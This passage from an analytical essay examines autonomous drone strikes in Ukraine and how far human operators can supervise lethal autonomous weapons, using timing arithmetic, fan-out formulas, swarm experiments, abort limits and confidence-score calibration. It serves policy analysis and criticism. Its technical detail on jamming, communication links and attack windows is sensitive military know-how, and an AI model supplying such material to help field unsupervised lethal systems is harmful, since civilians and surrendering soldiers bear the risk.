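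There is also some doubt about which drones supplied the data. Meduza says the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones, and Tu.no mentions only drones that hit the ground without exploding. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. If the code came only from other Molniyas, the conclusion about the fatal drone assumes that it carried the same software, which seems likely for drones of the same type in the same campaign.

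The accounts also differ about the images on the computers. Tu.no describes pictures and mapping that the drone made during the flight, while Meduza and Tom's Hardware describe terrain images loaded beforehand. Pictures from the flight, unlike stored maps, could help show what was in front of the camera before the crash.

On 1 July, before anyone died at the petrol station, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had attacked a Ukrainian site. This earlier description makes it less likely that officials invented the explanation after the deaths. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reports his view that the drones' navigation, search and attack were becoming fully autonomous, and that investigators had already found the same arrangement in the V2U. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous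 drones in the city since May. sUAS News reports that by July Russian forces were typically launching up to ten of the new Molniyas at various times of day.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. But the immediate cause of the deaths was probably a navigation failure rather than a targeting decision, because the drone hit a building on the way. Nobody has shown that the software had already selected a tank as its target.

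Even the word "fully" is open to dispute, because it depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit it. If it was the tank, the person chose a place and a category, and the drone chose the object. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the tank as the target. The difference could matter legally, because the UN group's June draft excluded weapons whose users determine the specific target.

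A pilot with working video might have steered round the apartment building, or turned away on seeing people below. But the pilot would still have been aiming for the same petrol station, and an explosion among propane tanks could have killed people there too. People had decided before launch to attack a petrol station in a city, and a link would have prevented the deaths only if someone had been willing to reconsider that decision.

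### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine appears to have used drones without a communication link two years earlier. New Scientist first reported this on 10 June 2026, under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, according to a notice from the Oxford Internet Institute. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who described the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

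Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports one man's account of an attack in eastern Ukraine around the middle of 2024. He said operators launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones then went into what he called "Terminator mode", searching a defined area and attacking whatever they recognised there. Nobody could see their video or call them back. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

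The evidence is much weaker than in Zaporizhzhia. The claim comes from one man with a drone business to promote, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The government has a reason to stay silent, since its rules forbid drones to target people autonomously in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal treats the report as unconfirmed but significant, partly because governments may react to such claims before anyone has verified them.

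Even if the account is true, it gives little evidence of how well the drones worked, and not enough to calculate an error rate. The later flight showed dead soldiers and a truck, but not which drone had hit what or what happened to the rest of the ten. It also could not show whether the soldiers had been fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic inferred that keeping people in the loop must have proved militarily better, but the company might also have stopped because of the government's ban. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Meduza reports, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, that Ukraine is now testing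 drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths as of August.

Once the link was cut, the boundary of the search area was the main protection for anyone who was not a lawful target. A commander might reasonably expect no civilians in a strip of ground between two armies, but wounded and surrendering soldiers are most likely to be there, and a drone that attacks everything it recognises cannot spare them.

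Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones operate in jammed areas without a pilot, no one can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. The Bakhmut test largely fits that description, but Zaporizhzhia fits it less well because investigators recovered code and images. Those investigators belonged to the side under attack, and they relied on drones that had failed to explode and on unencrypted data. Russia could close off that source of evidence with ordinary encryption.

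### Should a link be mandatory?

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that American autonomous weapons should keep a connection to a person, and that the reasons for having a human on the loop are not only moral. One military reason is that a weapon without a link can't be told that friendly troops have entered its search area or that a ceasefire has begun. Another is that it may repeat its errors. If ten drones run the same software and it misidentifies a type of farm vehicle as a rocket launcher, all ten may make the same mistake. An operator who saw the first strike could stop the other nine.

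The main objection to requiring a link is that the enemy can exploit it. If a weapon breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can protect everything within a jammer's reach by jamming the link. The enemy can also trace transmissions to the drone or its crew, or try to send false commands. Encryption and authentication make false commands much harder to send, but they don't stop the enemy from jamming the link with noise. If only one side accepts the requirement, jamming will stop its weapons while the other side's keep working.

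This is a good argument against requiring constant contact, but a weaker one against requiring contact when the weapon acquires a target. Under the second rule, an operator would have to see and approve the object, and the drone could then finish the attack without contact. The lock-on drones that both armies use in Ukraine already work like this. The rule would have forbidden the Bakhmut test and, if the tanks count as the target, the method the investigators describe in Zaporizhzhia. It would also leave a usually short gap between approval and impact when nobody could stop the attack.

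A looser rule would require only that the weapon carry a receiver, so that a commander could recall it when the frequencies were clear. This would sacrifice little secrecy. But the enemy could prevent a recall by jamming the order, and the weapon would then carry on.

The approval rule would prevent a force from hunting moving targets protected by jamming that breaks the link early. How much this would limit the force depends on how often such targets matter and how well other weapons can reach them, and there are no public figures for either. A petrol station doesn't move, so a person can choose one of its tanks from a photograph before launch, and the drone can compare that photograph with what its camera detects. Jamming therefore explains why an army would want a drone to steer itself to such a target, but not why the drone should select the target.

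Without such a rule, liability has to be based on what happened before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds that the UN group's 2026 report covers human control before and during use, but that once the enemy has jammed a drone, only what people entered beforehand counts towards liability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also considers a prosecution unlikely if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The proposed remedies are enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build these weapons. These measures might make forces more careful about launching, but they would not restore contact with a drone already in the air.

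### Cables and relays

Some drones avoid radio jamming by using a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as they fly. The link gives off no radio signal for detectors to pick up, and it carries clear video until impact, even when the drone is behind a building or close to the ground. Both armies in Ukraine have flown such drones in large numbers, which suggests that a force facing heavy jamming can still use weapons that an operator is able to monitor.

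The cable's spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn. Common spools hold 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre, and longer ones are available but weigh more. Used fibre lying across a field can lead the enemy back towards the crew. Drones circling over the same area may cut or tangle one another's cables, so the method suits single attacks far better than swarms or long searches.

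Radio contact can instead be extended with a relay, a second drone that flies high and further back and passes on the operator's signal. This restores the line of sight over a ridge or into a street, and shortens the distance from the last transmitter to the attacking drone. In the earlier example, a relay 2 kilometres from the attacking drone, with the same power as the operator's transmitter, would deliver a signal 25 times stronger than one from 10 kilometres away. The signal from the jammer 100 metres from the drone would still be about 400 times stronger than the relay's. A well-protected abort order could get through despite this, but ordinary video sent to a receiver under the same jamming could not.

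A relay must transmit, so the enemy can find it and shoot it down. If one relay serves twenty weapons, all twenty lose contact together, whereas a broken fibre cuts off only one weapon. A force can fly spare relays or let the weapons pass messages to each other, but this requires more transmissions and more equipment.

Where these methods work, they also weaken the legal defence that no supervised attack was feasible. A commander with cable-guided drones in stock would find it hard to argue this about a target 8 kilometres away. The commander could argue it much more easily for a munition that searches for hours far behind enemy lines, because a cable is too short and a relay may not survive.

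## How much time there is and how many weapons one person can supervise

A drone on an unbroken fibre-optic cable will still hit the wrong target if the order to abort arrives late. After the weapon recognises a target, its data takes a moment to reach the operator. The operator has to notice the attack, judge whether the target is right and send a command, and the weapon has to respond. Intervention works only if all this takes less time than remains before impact:

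data delay + noticing + judging + commanding + weapon's response < time to impact

### A ten-second attack

Suppose a drone recognises a vehicle 400 metres away and flies at it at 40 metres per second, so it will strike in 10 seconds. The video takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 2 seconds to notice the attack and 5 more to work out that the vehicle is an ambulance. The abort order and the drone's turn take 1 more second. That makes 9 seconds, and the drone turns away 40 metres short of the ambulance.

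At 50 metres per second, the drone would arrive in 8 seconds and the order would come too late. Recognising targets from further away gives the operator more time but a less detailed picture. At 800 metres the vehicle takes up a quarter of the image area it does at 400, so the operator may spend the extra seconds waiting for its markings to become visible.

Now suppose another drone attacks a different vehicle at the same moment. The operator finishes judging the ambulance after 8 seconds. Judging the other vehicle would take 5 more, but only 2 remain, so nobody reviews that attack. The operator would need 14 seconds in total to deal with both, and each further simultaneous attack would add 5 more.

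If drones need an operator's approval to attack, a missed review only means that the force loses a chance to attack, and the commander would soon notice that attacks weren't happening. If the drones attack unless the operator vetoes it, an attack that the operator didn't review goes ahead. The operator's overload is also hard to detect in this case, because operators do nothing both when they agree with an attack and when they never looked at it.

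In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre compares supervising an autonomous weapon to sitting in a self-driving car. He writes that in dense traffic at motorway speed, a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control". An attentive driver in a slow car might well be able to use the wheel to prevent an accident.

### Missile defence and slow searches

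A ship's defensive gun fires at missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds, which is less than the 9 seconds the drone's operator needed. If a person had to approve each shot, the missile would often reach the ship before the gun could fire.

Interceptor missiles with a longer range give the crew more time. If the radar detects the same attacking missile 60 kilometres away, the crew has 200 seconds, which is enough to approve one launch. But if thirty missiles arrive together, spending 5 seconds judging each one takes 150 of those seconds, and the interceptors still need time to reach them.

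Before an attack, the crew has time to choose when to switch the gun to automatic fire and which directions it may cover. During the attack, they have time to stop it after it has fired at something it should not have. They can therefore supervise the gun's general behaviour but not each shot.

An operator has more time when a munition is searching for a bridge or a fuel depot, because the target stays where it is. The munition can circle while the operator studies the picture, consults a lawyer or asks for a second drone to take a look. Waiting two minutes uses two minutes of fuel and adds some exposure to enemy fire. Requiring approval of each attack is therefore feasible, provided the link works.

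The time available to approve a strike on a moving vehicle falls somewhere in between, because a launcher can drive under trees while the operator hesitates. The common argument that modern war is too fast for human approval is convincing mainly for missile defence, and is a poor reason to let software choose which of the tanks at a petrol station to attack.

Designers also decide how much time the operator gets. They could make a drone announce its chosen target and then wait 30 seconds before diving. With the delays in the earlier example, an operator could review five simultaneous announcements in that time. Receiving, noticing and responding would take 4 seconds and judging the five targets would take 25, so a sixth would go unreviewed. A force could therefore limit how many attacks are in progress at once, which matters more for the operator than how many weapons are in the air.

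### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

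If a robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise seven robots. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to give six others 10 seconds each before returning to it.

This assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

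fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the same robots each wait 20 seconds before every interaction, one operator can supervise 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or 3, of them. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't realised that it needs attention.

Even with no waiting time, seven robots would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five robots would take up 50 seconds in every 70, just over that limit, so four would be safer.

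The formula is popular because testing every combination of people and machines is impractical. Without measures that predict performance, Crandall and Cummings (2007) point out, researchers would need an extremely large number of user studies. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The machines are of the same type and work independently of each other.
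- Average times are a good guide, so requests for help do not bunch together.
- Interaction time stays the same however many machines there are.

Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubt the last of these. An operator with more robots takes longer to pick the one that most needs help and to remember or rediscover what it was doing. They suspect that regaining this context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

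Software can choose which robot to show the operator next, but it can choose the wrong one. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to choosing which camera a security guard sees. If the system shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can slip past while the guard is looking at a different one. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard will see waving trees on a windy night.

### Four aircraft and a thirty-second veto

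Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions with different workloads. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from less to more automated.

In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless participants vetoed an action within 30 seconds. Participants still had to decide whether each action was appropriate and reroute the aircraft when something unexpected happened.

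The longest delays came from problems that participants hadn't noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds across the experiment, compared with 35 seconds for aircraft waiting in a queue. Typical lapses included leaving an aircraft circling after it should have fired and letting one fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell included all the waiting time in the formula for the busier session, the number of aircraft one person was predicted to handle fell by 36 per cent with the veto software and by as much as 67 per cent with another version.

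Software meant to help participants by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes instead led them to fixate on perfecting the schedule and neglect aircraft that needed immediate attention. When there was a lot of replanning to do, they built up longer queues than participants whose software only displayed the schedule as a timeline.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also doesn't show how often people would veto a wrongful strike, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and mainly measured delays. But it does cast doubt on the common assumption that the operator's main limitation is the amount of work. If that were true, automating the firing should have removed most of the problem, yet unnoticed events still cut capacity by about a third.

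### Why judging a target is harder than steering a robot

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Anyone can see that it needs help, and if the operator responds late, the only consequence is delay.

A weapon diving at the wrong vehicle looks the same on the screen as one diving at the right vehicle, because both report a match and fly towards it. Neglect time therefore has no clear meaning for such a weapon, which may search safely for an hour and then need a decision within 10 seconds.

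The average workload is also a poor guide. Suppose one person supervises twenty armed drones that each attack once every ten minutes, for a total of two attacks a minute. If noticing and judging each attack takes 7 seconds, the operator is busy for an average of 14 seconds in every minute. Yet if the attacks come at random times, there is about a 20 per cent chance that another one begins before the operator has finished with the current one. Real attacks bunch together more than this, because drones sent against the same column of vehicles tend to find it at the same time.

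Judging a target, unlike steering a robot round a rock, may also require information that the weapon's cameras cannot supply. To decide whether men unloading a lorry are soldiers, the operator may need to know what the lorry did an hour earlier, whether civilians use that road and whether friendly troops have moved. An operator who switches to another drone has to recall the equivalent facts about another place.

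People can save time when steering robots by giving many of them one order, but they have to judge each target separately. If a single command sends sixty drones to search a town and they find sixty different objects, anyone who wants to check those objects has sixty decisions to make.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field test of one person supervising a swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its goal was a swarm of up to 250 ground and air robots for operations in cities. At the final exercise, in November 2021, two teams brought their robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured how hard the work was for one team's commanders.

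A commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town and the robots moving through it. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases and added orders, such as surveying a building. Software usually chose the robots for each task, and the robots found their own routes. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams compares the commander's role to that of a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

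The researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3 per cent, indicated overload. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes.

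The average does not show the periods when the commander was overloaded. On a day when the team had to give a demonstration for visitors, 16 per cent of the commander's scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The highest score that day came as the commander tried to work out which drones were stuck over the launch area and why others were returning. The longest overload of the exercise came on another day, while the radio network was failing, and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

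Four minutes of overload may do little harm if the robots are photographing buildings and can carry on or fly home by themselves. But 24 consecutive 10-second attacks could take place in the same time.

The scores could be too low or too high. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model's average values, although watching the swarm was a large part of the job. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift. Stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have made the algorithm overestimate physical effort on the visitors' day. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would cope.

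One commander deployed more than 100 robots, but some of them were simulated. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different vehicles after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The shift with the most vehicles had two commanders, who divided the town between them. Even when one person commanded the swarm, other people changed batteries and watched for danger on the ground.

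For oversight of weapons, the study's most important limitation is that the commanders did not have to identify ambiguous targets. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. A drone read the tag's number, and the software looked up what it represented. The test therefore did not include partly hidden targets, people surrendering or vehicles that turned out to be ambulances. It measured how well a person could organise a swarm, but not whether that person would notice one robot attacking the wrong object.

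One episode came closer to that problem. On some shifts, the software mixed up simulated and real drones when it assigned tasks. A commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. The commander later described feeling "red lined" when such work was continual. So checking individual machines for a dangerous error was much harder than giving orders to groups.

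Adams calls the results a first step towards such systems, but says the machines must recover from problems without needing a person as often as every ten minutes. The fan-out formula similarly implies that one person could manage 100 robots that each needed 10 seconds of individual attention only if each could work alone for sixteen and a half minutes.

The other team at the final exercise made a more ambitious attempt to have a single operator command more than 150 vehicles, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). That, too, was mainly a test of directing machines.

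### The ratios that armed forces want

According to *GURU* (November 2026), a paper on automating critical operations, DARPA said in 2019 that military uncrewed aircraft usually had at least one operator each. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. A commander who can't communicate with an aircraft can't review its attacks, so those trials showed what the aircraft could do together but little about supervision.

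*GURU* proposes that people stop piloting and instead set goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft deal with anything urgent. It is more cautious about the OFFSET results than Adams and colleagues are, stressing that workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. Under its proposal, the operator would no longer steer but would still authorise actions. If each attack needs its own approval, the operator's queue of approvals grows with the number of attacks, however well the aircraft fly.

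Changing the size of a swarm during a mission may further strain its supervisor. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (April 2026) examines this question and cites earlier research on how a person's recent workload affects later performance. If a burst of attacks leaves a supervisor less ready for the next burst, average workload would understate how hard supervision is.

The pressure to give each person more machines comes partly from the number of machines militaries plan to field. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms. With one operator each, 1,000 drones flying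 at once need 1,000 operators. At a fan-out of 7 they need 143, and at 100 they need only 10. A force short of trained people will find the last figure attractive, but the evidence for it comes from tests in which nobody had to judge a real target.

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum number of weapons per supervisor. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, notes that the Pentagon wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and urges Congress to write a minimum level of human involvement into law. Unless such a law addressed the number of weapons per supervisor or the time allowed for review, a force could comply by assigning one nominal supervisor to a hundred drones.

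A single legal ratio of weapons to supervisors would be hard to justify. One person might responsibly supervise fifty munitions that search for fixed targets and wait for approval, but not two that dive within seconds of finding a vehicle. A requirement that somebody has enough time to review each attack would fit both cases better. Testers could check compliance by making several weapons find targets at once and counting the attacks that nobody reviewed.

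### How harm grows until someone regains control

A supervisor who is too late to stop one wrongful attack may still prevent the next. Scharre bases an argument about risk on this, using "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it or it stops by itself. This harm depends on the weapon's power and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to regain control.

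If a weapon waits for approval before every attack, the operator can refuse the next target when its software begins to fail. A supervised weapon that doesn't wait for approval keeps attacking until the operator understands what is wrong and intervenes. If nobody can reach it, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition or finishes its task.

If the twenty armed drones in the earlier example each attack once every ten minutes, and 5 per cent of their attacks are wrongful, they will make 60 attacks in 30 minutes, of which 3 on average will be wrongful. The first wrongful attack typically comes after about ten minutes. If the force then needs twenty minutes to learn of the mistake and stop the drones, it can expect two more. Cutting that delay to five minutes would reduce the average number of further wrongful attacks from 2 to 0.5, even if the software were no better at recognising targets.

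The weapons would have to be reusable drones with at least three shots each. Twenty single-use munitions can make at most twenty attacks, however long the force takes to react. Loading less ammunition therefore limits the harm even without a radio link or an alert supervisor, but it also limits what the force can do to the enemy.

A steady 5 per cent is also the easier case, because identical weapons can all repeat one software error, like the ten drones that mistake a farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. Scharre therefore argues that a force must consider all the weapons of a type that are operating at once. He cites the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the fault. If a similar flaw made half of the twenty drones' attacks wrongful, the drones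 would make 30 wrongful attacks in half an hour.

Human operators make mistakes too, as Scharre acknowledges, and a false intelligence report can mislead many of them at once. But they don't share a software flaw, as identical weapons can, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. Scharre also accepts that waiting for a person can be a military disadvantage, which a force has to weigh against the risk. His argument is strongest for long attacks by many identical weapons and matters less for a single munition, which can't repeat a mistake.

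A force could reduce the risk by sending its drones in stages. Suppose it launches five and checks their first five attacks before sending the other fifteen. If half of all attacks were wrongful, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of those five was wrongful. If the rate were 5 per cent, the chance would be 23 per cent. The check would therefore quickly expose a fault that often caused wrongful attacks, but would usually miss one that rarely did. It also works only if somebody can find out what the first drones hit.

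## What displays and controls let an operator see and do

An operator depends on a screen and a few controls, often on a tablet, to find out what the first drones hit or to stop the next one. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, takes three requirements for such a station from robotics research. The operator must be able to observe the weapon's state, predict its behaviour and influence it. Prediction is probably the hardest to support, because a map can easily show where a munition is but not which vehicle it will pick next.

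### What the screen can show

Each kind of information allows a different check:

| On the screen | What the operator can catch | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | A vehicle that the software has misidentified, or people walking into view | Any independent look at the object |
| Position on a map | A weapon approaching friendly troops or a hospital | The ability to spot a genuine target in a forbidden place |
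| Proposed target | A wrong choice, before the dive starts | Knowledge of which of several vehicles the weapon will hit |
| Confidence score | A doubtful match that deserves a longer look | Any way to rank proposals by how doubtful they are |
| System health | A dirty lens, a navigation fault or a weakening link | A warning that the other readings may be wrong |
| Signs of civilians | A genuine military target that has become unlawful to attack | The main evidence for judging proportionality |

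Signs of civilians are the hardest to detect automatically. The American manufacturer AeroVironment advertises onboard software that detects people, vehicles and vessels, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025). A box around a person can attract the operator's attention, but it doesn't show whether that person is a soldier or a farmer. The operator has to work that out from the video, or from information other people add to the map, such as the locations of clinics and the roads refugees are using.

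### What the controls can do

An approve button makes the weapon hold its fire until a person responds, but it is of little use if the screen doesn't show the information the operator needs to decide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an active conflict who approved proposals from targeting software in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the software had classified the target. An operator might recognise a tank on clear video in twenty seconds, but can't assess the software's reasoning if the screen doesn't show it.

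A veto cancels a proposed attack before it starts, and an abort breaks off one that is under way. An operator who has only a veto cannot stop the attack if a bus arrives during the weapon's dive, while one who has only an abort has to let a bad attack begin before stopping it.

Retasking sends the weapon to a different target or back to searching. Without it, stopping an attack may mean losing the munition, which gives the operator a reason to let a doubtful attack continue.

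Changing the search area is the only one of these controls that can prevent attacks the weapon hasn't yet proposed. In the six-hour search example, a commander who learned at ten o'clock that families were driving into the valley could remove their road from the area and let the munition search the rest. Without this control, the commander would have to recall the munition or accept the risk.

Crews of ships' defensive guns have similar controls. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how crews set minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that fits those values. If the gun stops responding to commands, the crew can physically disable it, which nobody can do to a munition in flight.

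Designers also have to decide how easy each control should be to use. Because a mistaken abort usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, it makes sense to require two deliberate actions to approve an attack on a fixed target but only one to abort it. The screen should also confirm when the weapon has received an order. Otherwise, an operator who presses abort and sees the munition continue towards its target can't tell whether the order is late or lost.

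### Can an operator call off the final dive?

Manufacturers describe the operator's screens in more detail than the limits on aborting an attack. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), the datasheet for a tube-launched munition with an anti-armour warhead, lists a mission planner, daylight and infrared cameras, and a tablet on which the operator taps a target. Onboard software detects and classifies vehicles, aircraft and vessels. The operator can "wave off" the munition and later send it back to attack, but the datasheet doesn't give the latest point at which a wave-off still works.

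Accounts of the US Army's Switchblade 600 differ on how late an operator can intervene. Soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division fired one at Fort Hood, Texas, on 15 September 2025. According to the Army's report, *1st Cavalry Division conducts first Switchblade 600 live fire at Fort Hood* (Ashley, 2025), operators use the onboard cameras to identify and select a target and can wave off a strike in mid-flight. One operator, Specialist Drake Cross, said that after locking on "you can adjust right up until impact". But Army Recognition's *US Army Armored Brigade Fires Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition* puts the limit for a wave-off at the terminal phase, the last part of the attack.

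Both accounts could be right, because moving the aim from a tank's turret to its engine takes a small correction, while abandoning the attack requires enough height and speed to climb away. Cross's remark is therefore weak evidence that an operator can call off the dive in its last seconds.

The operator of a SkyStriker, a loitering munition from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, can abort an attack up to two seconds before impact, according to Israel Defense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* and Army Technology's *SkyStriker Tactical Loitering Munition, Israel*. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* gives the sudden appearance of civilians as a reason to send the munition back to circling.

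Elbit Systems' datasheet *SkyStriker* (2022) lists a top dive speed of 300 knots, or about 154 metres per second. At that speed, the munition would travel about 310 metres in its last two seconds. If the operator needs 8 seconds to receive the video, notice a child and make a judgement, as in the earlier ambulance example, adding the final two seconds means the child would have to come into view at least 10 seconds before impact. At top speed, the munition would then be about 1.5 kilometres away, where a child might be hard to see.

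Anduril's Bolt-M is a quadcopter that a soldier can carry in a backpack. According to TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026), the US Marine Corps ordered more than 600 after 13 months of testing, for delivery between February 2026 and April 2027. Dan Leighton, who runs the programme at Anduril, told TWZ that the software leaves the operator four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. An operator who decides that the target is a civilian can fly the drone home and disarm it. According to *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*, the operator draws a box round any object on the screen to make the drone follow it, and the drone keeps guiding itself during the final attack if the link fails. Once the link has failed, an operator who has boxed the wrong car cannot correct the mistake.

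According to Janes, Israel Aerospace Industries says operators of its Mini Harpy can stop an attack "at any stage". This can't be literally true, because every munition reaches a point where it is too close to turn away. Buyers would learn more from a test showing how many of 100 attempted aborts succeeded at five, three and two seconds before impact.

Most of these weapons are easier to supervise than a fully autonomous one. The operators of the Switchblade in Texas, the SkyStriker and the Bolt-M pick the target, so they have already looked at it by the time the dive begins. An operator whose weapon picks its own target may have to start judging that target as the dive begins.

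### What a confidence score measures

Target-recognition software may display a number next to its proposal, such as 0.87 for "rocket launcher". The number measures roughly how closely the object resembles the launchers in the software's training images. It often looks like a probability without being a reliable one.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the last layer of a neural network that classifies images commonly converts its raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across all categories. This step does not make the scores match how often the network is right. If a network has been trained to recognise only launchers, tanks and lorries, it will still give a combine harvester three scores that add up to 1, and one of them may be high.

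A score is "calibrated" if it matches the actual success rate. For example, predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar settings.

Franck and colleagues tested a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into vehicles and animals, and found that its scores were far too extreme. They corrected each score *x* with the formula

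corrected score = δ*x*^γ ÷ (δ*x*^γ + (1 − *x*)^γ)

If δ and γ are both 1, the score stays the same. The best fit to the data was δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, which turns a raw score of 0.99 into about 0.66 and 0.9999 into only about 0.81. An operator who trusted every classification scored at 0.99 would be wrong about one time in three. These figures apply only to that network and those photographs, but they show how far a score can be from the actual success rate.

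A correction may also stop working when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, finds that corrections fitted to familiar data fail in unfamiliar conditions, and mentions heavy rain and snow as changes that upset a detector's estimates. In an experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects, so reliable confidence scores don't guarantee a good detector. War also changes the targets. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that new uniforms can make a classifier less accurate and that its surroundings differ more from the training data the longer a conflict lasts.

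Franck and colleagues propose a chart that compares each prediction with its outcome once that is known, and raises an alarm when the predictions become less well calibrated. This could work well in a factory, where an inspector soon finds out whether a part was faulty. It would be much harder to use with munitions, because a force often doesn't learn what they hit.

### Ten launchers among a thousand vehicles

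Software can mislead an operator even when it works as well in the field as it did in tests. Suppose engineers test it on pictures of 1,000 launchers and 1,000 lorries and set it to flag anything that scores above 0.9. It flags 900 launchers and 50 lorries, so about 95 per cent of its flags in the test are correct.

A force then sends the software to a valley with 10 launchers and 990 lorries. At the same error rates, it flags 9 launchers and about 50 lorries. A flag is now right only about 15 per cent of the time, because launchers are much rarer in the valley than in the test. Intelligence that narrowed the search to a likely launch site would help more than a slightly better classifier.

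Suppose also that three of the nine launchers are so close to homes that the expected civilian harm from attacking them would be excessive. Then only 6 of the 59 flags, about 10 per cent, mark launchers that the force may lawfully attack. The confidence score cannot reflect this, because it measures only how closely an object resembles a launcher, not the civilians nearby or the military value of the strike.

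Puscas discusses a display that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. It is unclear whether 87 per cent is enough to justify an attack, what the other 13 per cent stands for, and whether the screen should present the figure as certainty or as doubt. The word "legitimate" also makes a measure of resemblance look like a legal conclusion.

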